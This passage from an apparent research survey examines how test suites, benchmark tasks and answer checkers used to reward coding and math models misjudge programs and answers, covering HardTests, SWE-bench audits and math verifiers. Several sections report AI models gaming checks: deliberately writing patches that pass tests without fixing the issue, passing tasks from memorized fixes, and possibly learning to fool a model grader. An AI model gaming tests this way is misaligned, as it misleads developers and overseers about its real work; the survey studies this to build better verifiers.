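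On human-written programs, HardTests accepts more wrong programs than TACO does at every difficulty level, so its advantage there comes from accepting more of the correct ones (89% against 74% on the hardest problems). A likely reason it accepts more wrong programs, according to He and colleagues, is that HardTests is best at catching slow programs, and only 14.9% of the wrong human programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 30.0% of the models' wrong programs. Which suite has the lower false positive rate therefore depends on whether people or models wrote the programs.

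### Errors in the official verdicts

The official judge also accepts some wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a problem statement and one correct program, and asked them to write inputs that would break wrong programs. The agents never saw the official tests or the submissions under audit. A submission counted as wrong only if its output differed from the consensus of accepted human programs on an input that satisfied the problem's rules. Among 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted, one agent's tests exposed 589 wrong ones, or 2.9%. Five agents together found at least 906, or 4.4%. These counts exclude programs that were merely slow.

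An error of a few percent in the official judge hardly matters when the measured precision is 18% or 56%, but it does at difficulty 1, where the two suites differ by only a point or two. The judge may also be less accurate on hard problems, but Xie and colleagues don't break down their results by difficulty.

### How to write harder tests

The simplest method is to ask a language model for test inputs and their expected outputs. But a model can't write out large inputs, such as a tree with 100,000 nodes. It also often gets the outputs wrong, which makes the tests reject correct programs. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), 75.6% of a model's checkable tests had the right output on the APPS dataset, and 70.8% did on the harder CodeContests.

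HardTests avoids both problems. GPT-4o writes programs that generate the inputs, and human solutions supply the outputs. There are four kinds of input:

- GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, modeled on the examples in the problem statement.
- A generator program produces random inputs across the full range of allowed sizes.
- For problems with distinct kinds of answer, such as "yes" and "no", a separate generator for each kind replaces the random one. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass.
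- GPT-4o describes flawed programs that a contestant might write, works out when they would fail, and writes generators for those cases.

Another AtCoder problem shows why the last kind is useful. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up, along a row of squares with different heights. A program from the 14B model tried every starting square. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program is fast even with 100,000 squares. GPT-4o suggested a row of steadily decreasing heights. Every walk on that row continues to the end, so the program ran out of time.

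However, most of the improvement on hard problems came from a simpler change, the addition of large inputs. For the 7B model at difficulty 4+, GPT-4o's small inputs alone gave a precision of 8.0%. Adding the random and answer-specific generators raised it to 47.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed programs raised it to 55.9%.

A second generated program discards inputs that break the problem's rules. The pipeline then runs up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs and accepts the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of them. It produces an average of 39 tests per problem, at a cost of about $0.23. The pipeline succeeded on 81.9% of the 32,500 problems He and colleagues tried. It most often failed because all of the supposedly correct solutions were wrong.

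Stronger models write better tests, but the tests' precision still falls as problems get harder. On 500 AtCoder problems, the precision of GPT-4o's tests fell from 99.5% at difficulty 1 to 84.2% at difficulty 4. The precision of Claude Sonnet 4's tests fell from 99.5% to 93.2%.

Coding agents that can run and revise their own tests do better still. Xie and colleagues gathered 63 wrong programs that had passed the public examples for 41 recent Codeforces problems. An agent's tests caught 95.2% of them, compared with 80.9% for the best older method.

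All of these methods need correct programs, so they can't be used on problems that nobody has solved. For such problems, He and colleagues had a model write a slow exhaustive solution, which is often easier to write than a fast one, and used it to compute the outputs for small inputs. To catch slow programs, they added one very large input that a program passes by finishing in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for an earlier method in which a model wrote the outputs itself. Both methods rejected fewer than 3% of correct programs. A false positive rate of 17.7% would be very damaging at a low pass rate, and the method works only if exhaustive search can solve the small cases.

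### Tests that nobody can pass

Many of the mutated tests that seemed to improve CodeContests so much in 2022 were invalid, because changing an input at random often breaks the rules of the problem. For example, if a problem promises a graph without cycles, a mutation can easily add one, and a correct program may then crash or print nonsense. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked all 1.18 million mutated tests and found that only 67.1% were valid. CodeContests also had no custom output judges, so it rejected nearly every correct program on more than 4,000 problems.

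Wang and colleagues rebuilt the tests with a team of language-model agents. One agent writes a program that generates inputs, another writes a program that checks them against the rules and reports any violations back, and a third writes the output judge. The researchers ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on both the old and new tests, and counted the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The new version had over 80% more such problems than the old one, even though it used about 25 tests per problem and the old one used 101. With 98 tests per problem, the new version had almost twice as many as the old one.

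The same dataset can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on which type of error a study measures. The 2022 estimate was based only on accepted programs, so it could not detect a programming problem whose tests rejected every program.

### Training on better tests

Both teams also trained models to see whether better tests make them better at programming. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They then evaluated the models on 105 recent contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

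| Model | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Each of the 105 problems accounts for almost a full point, and each set of tests had only one training run, so the first column is weak evidence. The 7.6-point gap in the second column is more convincing.

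A related experiment gave less clear results. The team fine-tuned the same model on its own programs, one for each of 4,989 problems. Training on programs that passed HardTests gave a 36.0% success rate in one attempt, compared with 34.0% for failing programs and 32.8% for a random choice. All three rates were lower than the model's rate without fine-tuning. It's hard to see why a random mixture should do more harm than programs that all failed, so differences of a point or two in these experiments may well be noise.

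Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and the new tests raised its success rate on LiveCodeBench from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones, and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The gain was larger on medium problems (2.6 points) than on hard ones (1.1 points), whereas we might expect the largest gain on hard problems if bad tests did most of their harm there. This is weak evidence against that idea, because the difficulty labels apply to the benchmark and not to the training problems, and because a policy that rarely solves hard problems has few correct programs to learn from, however good the tests are.

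### The price of stricter tests

Tests that catch more wrong programs tend to reject more correct ones. On one Codeforces problem, HardTests rejected three slow programs that a rival method accepted, but it also rejected the only correct program because the time limit was too tight for the machine that ran it. He et al. say that adding their harder inputs always lowered recall by less than one point. Their own table shows larger losses on the hardest problems, where recall for the 14B model fell from 98.6% with small inputs alone to 93.9% with the full suite. The full suite is still better overall, because it raised precision from 17.1% to 59.7%.

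It isn't always clear whether a program that fails a stricter test is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added model-generated tests to CodeContests because the original tests were too weak. On 81 of 257 sampled problems, the original tests accepted more than 5% of wrong programs. But some programs labeled "correct" failed the new tests. Chambon and colleagues point out that in such cases the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may have several valid answers.

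To solve this, they removed tests that too many correct programs failed, then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still accepted more than 5% of wrong programs or rejected more than 25% of correct ones. Together with other filters, this reduced 12,275 problems to 2,723. They warn that strict filtering can leave mostly easy problems, because it removes any problem whose new tests expose many errors and keeps those whose original tests were already adequate.

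Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) observed such a shift in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 examples at a time, varying the number of model-written tests each program had to pass from one to four. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the trained model by about 3 points, but requiring more than two made it worse again. Each extra test also removed a disproportionate share of the problems that another model had rated hard. This could mean that model-written tests are wrong more often on hard problems, or that the programs are. Gureja and colleagues blame the tests, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations without a trusted judge.

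Losing hard problems may itself make the trained model worse. In another comparison, Gureja and colleagues held the size of the dataset constant and required programs to pass only 60% of the tests. A model trained on data with 40% hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on data with 20%.

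## Expert audits: tests for software repair tasks that models fail

Tests for contest problems often accept wrong programs. In software repair, rejecting correct fixes is just as important an error. The task is to fix a reported problem in a large existing program, and the report usually leaves much of the fix unspecified, so a test can reject good work by requiring a detail that the report doesn't mention. Developers increasingly use such tasks for training. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that 24 of the 39 representative models released since February 2025 use reinforcement learning.

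### From a bug report to a reward

Most collections of these tasks copy the method of SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. Its builders started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 Python projects on GitHub and filtered them down to 2,294 tasks. Each task includes an issue (a user's or developer's description of a problem), the code from before a human fixed it, the human fix, and two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

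The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests. It writes a patch, and the checker applies it and runs both kinds of test. The patch earns the reward only if every test passes.

Before admitting a task, the builders confirm that the human fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves a model can earn the reward. It doesn't prove that every correct fix earns it, or that incorrect fixes don't. The tests came with one fix, and the people who wrote them had no reason to allow for others.

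OpenAI knew of such problems in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of these 500 were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged every human fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

### OpenAI's audit of the failures

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported.

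The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow because they required one way of implementing the fix. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide because they checked for behavior the task description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One narrow test suite comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers declare. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test in the file can run, even if it fixes the diagrams.

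The example of a wide suite is from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$, but it missed the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ was divisible by $p$. The human pull request fixed this along with two other problems. The task description covers only the missing root, but the tests cover all three fixes. OpenAI's models often repaired the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two fixes.

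Nearly all of these faults make tests reject correct work, but OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that accept wrong patches make a task look solved, so this sample could hardly have revealed them.

### What a sample of failures can show

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to 82 of them. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the fault rate for the whole of SWE-bench Verified would be 16.4%. This minimum is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

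The audit also doesn't show that harder tasks have worse tests. Suppose the 82 faults were spread randomly across the 500 tasks, and each one kept o3 from passing consistently. The model would then have solved 362 of the 418 sound tasks, or 87%. With that solve rate and 82 faulty tasks out of 500, the selection formula from the theory section gives a faulty share of 59.4% among the unsolved tasks, which matches the audit. Faults that were more common on hard tasks could produce the same share. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have needed to audit some of the tasks that o3 solved and compare tasks that people rated easy with those they rated hard.

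### Passing from memory

OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning includes a guess that such a parameter was added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, so its training data apparently included information about later versions of the project.

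OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns to find memorized details of every task. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI also reports evidence that models succeed more often on tasks that were in their training data, because they have learned details that the tests require but the description omits.

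Memory may not explain all 31 successes. A model can guess a natural function name, as OpenAI concedes in the pylint case, though the benchmark was not meant to measure that skill either. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

### An audit that did not start from failures

Zhang and colleagues avoided OpenAI's sampling problem by auditing a whole training set, SWE-Gym, regardless of how often models solved its tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests without seeing the task's solve rate. When either model flagged an assertion, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if an alternative fix failed the tests and at least one of the models judged that fix reasonable.

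By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. The researchers repaired some of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. They then compared which tasks they could not repair with how often a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had solved each task in eight attempts.

| Share of tasks with a fault | Never solved | Solved 1 to 7 times |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 74% | 20% |
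| Both model families confirm the fault | 68% | 13% |
| Human labels from another project | 61% | 21% |
| One fail-to-pass test | 62% | 12% |
| Two or three such tests | 78% | 24% |
| Four or more such tests | 83% | 32% |

The contrast is large by every measure, including the human labels, but much of it must come from the faults themselves, since a test that rejects correct fixes makes a task look hard. The repairs confirm this, because once the issue included the missing requirement, the model solved the task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

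In the last three rows, faults become more common in both columns as the number of tests grows. A larger change to a program probably brings more tests with it, and each additional test could require something the task doesn't state. If so, larger repairs have less reliable test suites for a reason unrelated to any model's score. However, the number of tests is only a rough measure of difficulty.

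Faults on unsolved tasks also do little damage in training, because a group in which every reward is zero gives GRPO no training signal. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, never-solved faulty tasks supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups that affected the policy. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of these. One such task is to add a warning that a feature of the pandas library will be removed, and a hidden test requires the exact wording of the official warning. All eight responses in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the official wording passed. Four others failed only that test, so the update favored knowledge of the exact wording.

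Developers often drop the tasks that a model never solves, but this mostly removes tasks whose faults are harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on the remaining tasks gave no average gain over training on the original set on two benchmarks. Training on audited tasks of the same measured difficulty gave gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points. These differences are only suggestive because each training set had just three runs.

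### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger code changes and human-written requirements, but it withdrew the advice in July. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two.

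The filter covered every public task, so 30% is an estimate for the whole set, unlike the 59.4% from February. The estimate may still miss many test suites that are too loose, because the filter relied partly on failed attempts. The engineers named weak coverage as the most common fault on 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so on 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier forum post, also covered the full set and put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%. Its author raised this with the benchmark's makers but got no reply.

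In October, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI responded with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The team reports that it repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
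| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% total is more than double OpenAI's estimate, but 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop the checker from running a whole project's tests and exhausting its memory. The first two rows, which total 156 tasks (21%), are closer to what OpenAI was looking for.

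Dan and colleagues tested each revised instruction by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix. They kept the instruction only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and at least one system solves each task. Better models and the removal of 89 tasks account for part of the rise from 80.3%, but the repairs clearly helped too. Before the repairs, every system in the comparison had failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions later changed. The frontier systems now all solve 15 of them.

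The team first had an AI agent and a human auditor compare each instruction with its tests and the human fix. It then had strong coding agents attempt the tasks and studied their failures, which led it to suspect faults in 39 tasks that had passed the first check. Some faults were found only because an agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it. This is worrying for problems beyond the reach of current models, because this method can't find such faults until a model can write a reasonable solution.

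### Wrong patches that pass

Software tests also accept incorrect patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from sympy, where a geometry function wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch passed all the tests, but it failed to raise the error when a coordinate really was complex, while the human fix still did.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the issue, then compared each passing patch with the human fix on a range of inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the human fix for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An earlier version of the study reported 28.6% because it included three tasks where the supposedly wrong patches were the human fix or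 equivalent to it.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised it to 57.8% when shown part of the human fix and to 32.0% without it. Different behavior isn't always wrong, and counting only differences on cases that the issue describes lowers the three rates to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so none of these figures describes the benchmark as a whole. Even on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

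We can learn little about difficulty from Rajan's results. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 points more often than other tasks with the same human difficulty rating. Most of that gap arises because the exploitable tasks are ones that models can pass at all. On many of the other tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found no passing patch, right or wrong, so its failure to exploit them is not evidence that their tests are strict.

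These rates measure what the tests permit when a model is trying to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 patches that another team had used as training data because the patches passed their tests, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher share, 26.1%, among the distinct passing patches from their 9B model. They counted any patch that broke working behavior, if two models judged it incorrect and a script demonstrated the damage. Rajan required a difference on a case that the issue describes.

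The share of passing patches that were wrong stayed between 19% and 36% at every pass count. With a fixed false positive rate, that share would have risen steeply as successes became rarer, so the false positive rate must have been lower on the harder tasks. If a quarter of passing patches are wrong at every pass count and the tests accept every correct patch, the tests accept about 3% of wrong patches where one attempt in eight passes and about 64% where seven in eight pass. Contest tests showed no such pattern. The pattern here arises partly because difficulty was measured by pass count, and loose tests let more attempts pass, which makes their tasks look easier.

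Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an effort to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, but the team first had to remove or revise new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because they required particular behavior of the human fix.

### What maintainers would accept

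Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, can judge more about a patch than any test suite can check. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by AI models without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68%. After correcting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

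A patch that a maintainer rejects is not necessarily a false positive. The reviewers' reasons ranged from bad style to a failure to solve the problem, and by the standard of this kind of training, a correct patch should be rewarded even if it is untidy.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and was not selected for issues that models persistently fail. OpenAI's engineers also checked whether a correct fix could fail, while METR asked whether a patch that had failed was good enough to merge, and maintainers reject many patches for reasons that no test covers.

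An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used much larger tasks: the human fixes changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR staff found none of the patches they reviewed ready to merge. Together, the two studies are only weak evidence that checkers become less reliable as tasks get harder, because the earlier one covered just 18 tasks and one model, and METR warns that the results are not strictly comparable.

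Maintainer approval is also an imperfect standard. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents with 5,044 by humans from the same popular projects and period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes.

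## Audits of answer matching in mathematics

When a math problem has a single final answer, checking is much simpler than in programming because the checker only has to compare two short expressions, the model's answer and the stored reference answer. Widely used checkers still reject many correct answers, usually for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

### From a response to a verdict

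Models write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language with many ways to write the same expression. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with one half in a box. Before comparing the two, a rule-based checker extracts the answer from the response, typically by copying the contents of the last box or the text after a phrase such as "the answer is". If the model forgets the box or writes a whole sentence inside it, the checker may copy the wrong text or nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

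Next, the checker normalizes both answers. For example, it may delete spaces and replace the LaTeX command for a large fraction with the one for an ordinary fraction. Each variation needs its own rule, and a missing rule makes two equivalent answers look different.

The checker then compares the answers as text. If they differ, many programs also compare them as numbers, within some tolerance, and then as symbols, using algebra software. The symbolic step often fails because the software misreads an answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the reference answer was $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and the model wrote $-4in$. The software didn't recognize them as equal because the symbols were in a different order and the $i$ was in a different typeface. In another case, both answers were the same infinite product, but one used $n$ as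 its index and the other used $m$.

Other answers are equivalent only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* points out that π/4 and 45° can be the same angle, but a program given only the two answers can't determine that the question is about angles. Answers written in words are also hard to match. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "all real numbers except −4", which should match $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$.

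### Rewriting the reference answer

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these failures without a human judge by rewriting reference answers. Some rewrites, such as adding a period at the end, were certain to preserve the meaning, so any rejection was an error. Others deliberately changed the meaning, which made any acceptance an error. The audit covered 4,990 answers, 43 kinds of rewrite and four checkers, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

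| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Text, then number, then symbol | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, which give different results on half of the equivalent pairs. Both settings accept the number one half as an answer, but reject it when a period follows.

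The text normalizer, the simplest program, ranks first partly because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. The normalizer rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but neither counted against it. If they had, its acceptance rate would have been about 87%, the same as the three-step checker's. The three-step checker accepted every equivalent answer it could read. Its failures were all crashes, which a training program would probably score as zero.

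When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, that checker rejected all 1,081 wrong answers where the reference was below 10,000 but accepted all 206 where the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The first checker's numerical step allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It accepts the answer at this step without running the exact comparison that should follow. It would also accept an estimate of 1,234,500 for a count of 1,234,567. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and large counts may well be more common in advanced ones, but the audit doesn't sort its answers by difficulty.

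The acceptance rates in the table are not estimates of recall in training, because models don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the three-step checker moves slightly ahead of the text normalizer.

### Recall on real responses

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured three rule-based checkers on real responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o as the more trusted judge. On math problems, every checker had a precision of about 99% or higher, but recall was lower and varied by dataset.

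| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Math-Verify does much better on MATH here than in either row of Xin's table, so the formatting it handles badly is probably less common in real responses than in the audit.

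Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of over 250,000 math training problems, then re-examined 226,000 responses that a common rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these judgments by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by formatting and notation.

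The paper's abstract describes this as 38% of all the model's responses, but it is 38% of the rejected ones. The model wrote about a million responses, so the 87,000 wrongly rejected ones are about 9% of them. If the checker accepted most of the others, and nearly all of those it accepted were correct, its false negative rate was around 10%. That is close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems.

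The share of rejections that are mistaken is also a misleading guide to difficulty, because it tends to be highest on easy problems. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct responses and all wrong ones. On problems that the policy solves 90% of the time, the checker wrongly rejects 9% of responses and correctly rejects 10%, so nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. On problems the policy solves 20% of the time, only about 2% of rejections are mistakes. This may be why the share in Xu and colleagues' data was highest, at over 50%, for a collection of Chinese school problems.

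Selecting hard problems by their measured pass rate should increase the share of false negatives, because rejecting correct answers makes a problem look harder. For one training experiment, Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 problems that models had rarely solved according to the checkers. False negatives then made up as much as 20% of the responses, about twice the share in the original data, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the policies were different.

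### Hard problems or awkward answers?

Among the four math datasets in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, recall is lowest on Skywork-OR1, which the paper describes as challenging. Math-Verify's false negative rate rises from 5% on MATH to 12% on Skywork-OR1, and VERL's rises from 8% to 22%. There is no obvious reason why formatting errors such as a stray period should be more common on hard problems. Math-Verify's precision also falls, from 99.9% to 98.8%, although a lower pass rate could account for that.

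Recall is far lower on WebInstruct-Verified than on competition mathematics, although its problems, which cover subjects such as physics and finance, are not necessarily harder. The variety of answers explains this better than difficulty does.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* also found that checkers have lower recall on stronger models' answers. Its explanation is that strong models solve complex problems that weak models can't, and the checkers misjudge the answers to those problems. If that is right, recall is worse on harder problems, and testing a checker on a weak model's responses overestimates its recall. But the study doesn't compare models on problems that both solved, so recall may instead be lower because strong models write their answers in more varied ways.

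The clearest link between difficulty and matching errors is the form of the answer. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 37.5% of equivalent sets but only 0.2% of equivalent square roots. The other three checkers either rejected nearly all the sets or crashed. Sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the datasets Xin drew from, so these failures barely affect an average over existing problems. Xu and colleagues observe that researchers often exclude problems whose answers are hard to check with rules, which partly explains why sets and intervals are rare.

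Some problems in advanced mathematics have answers that are hard to match by rule. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example where the reference answer is a family of functions $f(x) = ax + b$, with a condition on $a$ written in notation that the problem defines. A model gave the same family but stated the condition in words, saying that $a$ has no prime factor above $10^{100}$. Two of three rule-based programs rejected the model's answer.

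Aggarwal and colleagues built a training set of graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. To choose a checker, they collected cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had two people judge each one. Math-Verify was right in only 10 of the 168 cases where the two people agreed. The sample excludes all answers on which the two checkers agreed, so this result doesn't give Math-Verify's overall error rate.

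Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 88. The researchers sampled equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, so these counts don't show which error is more common. But the 88 wrong acceptances do show that the near-perfect precision measured on simpler answers may not carry over to complicated ones. The choice of checker also mattered much more when training on the new problems. Replacing Math-Verify with a strong model grader improved a small model's average score by 15.5 points when it trained on those problems, compared with 2 points when it trained on competition problems with mostly numerical answers.

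Writing more rules is one way to deal with this. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of textbook and olympiad physics problems, sorts answers into nine types and uses a different rule for each. For ranking models, it also sends rejected answers to a language model to be checked again. The training reward omits this step because a policy might learn to fool the language model, which means accepting more false negatives.

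A very hard problem can have an answer that is trivial to match. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even varied olympiad answers need not cause many errors. Luong and colleagues had a language model compare the final answers in 800 solutions to olympiad problems with reference answers, and it disagreed with human experts on only nine. Most matching errors on hard problems therefore seem to come from how the answer is written, and developers can avoid many of them by choosing different problems or a better matcher.

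### Wrong reference answers

Better matching doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong, because the checker then rewards only responses that arrive at the same wrong answer.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems by mathematicians, shows how common errors in a benchmark can be. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Models submit a short Python function that returns the answer, which avoids most formatting trouble. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The published counts allow a comparison between the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the exceptionally difficult Tier 4.

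| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The harder tier did not have a higher error rate, and with only 50 problems the five-point difference means little. However, Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and fewer than 2% of the others, which suggests that errors in the hardest problems are more difficult to fix. An AI-assisted review may also miss more errors in problems the models can't solve, so 38% could be an underestimate. The figures don't separate wrong reference answers from faulty problem statements, either of which can lead the checker to reject a correct solution.

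Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, has similar problems. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review each question and several models attempt it eight times, before internal experts made the final decision. They approved only 668 questions (27%) as released, revised another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, in some cases because the team lacked the expertise to decide.

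The 73% includes questions revised to fix ambiguous wording or missing assumptions, as well as uncertain questions that may be sound, so it is not the share of reference answers that are incorrect. The scores of eight models allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a wrong statement or answer. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on the revised benchmark as a whole and by 30 to 40 points on those questions. If those questions account for nearly all of the overall gain, they make up about a quarter of the set. Zhai and colleagues also found that errors in a question or its answer were strongly associated with the models' confidence, so confidence could help reviewers decide which questions to check first.

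These are benchmarks, and training sets usually get much less expert attention. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes an automatic screen for a science and mathematics training set in which some answer keys were wrong. A strong model attempted each problem once, and the screen kept the problem if a second model judged that the answer matched the key. About 80% of the dataset passed. The strong model then attempted each remaining problem four times, and another 8% passed with at least one match.

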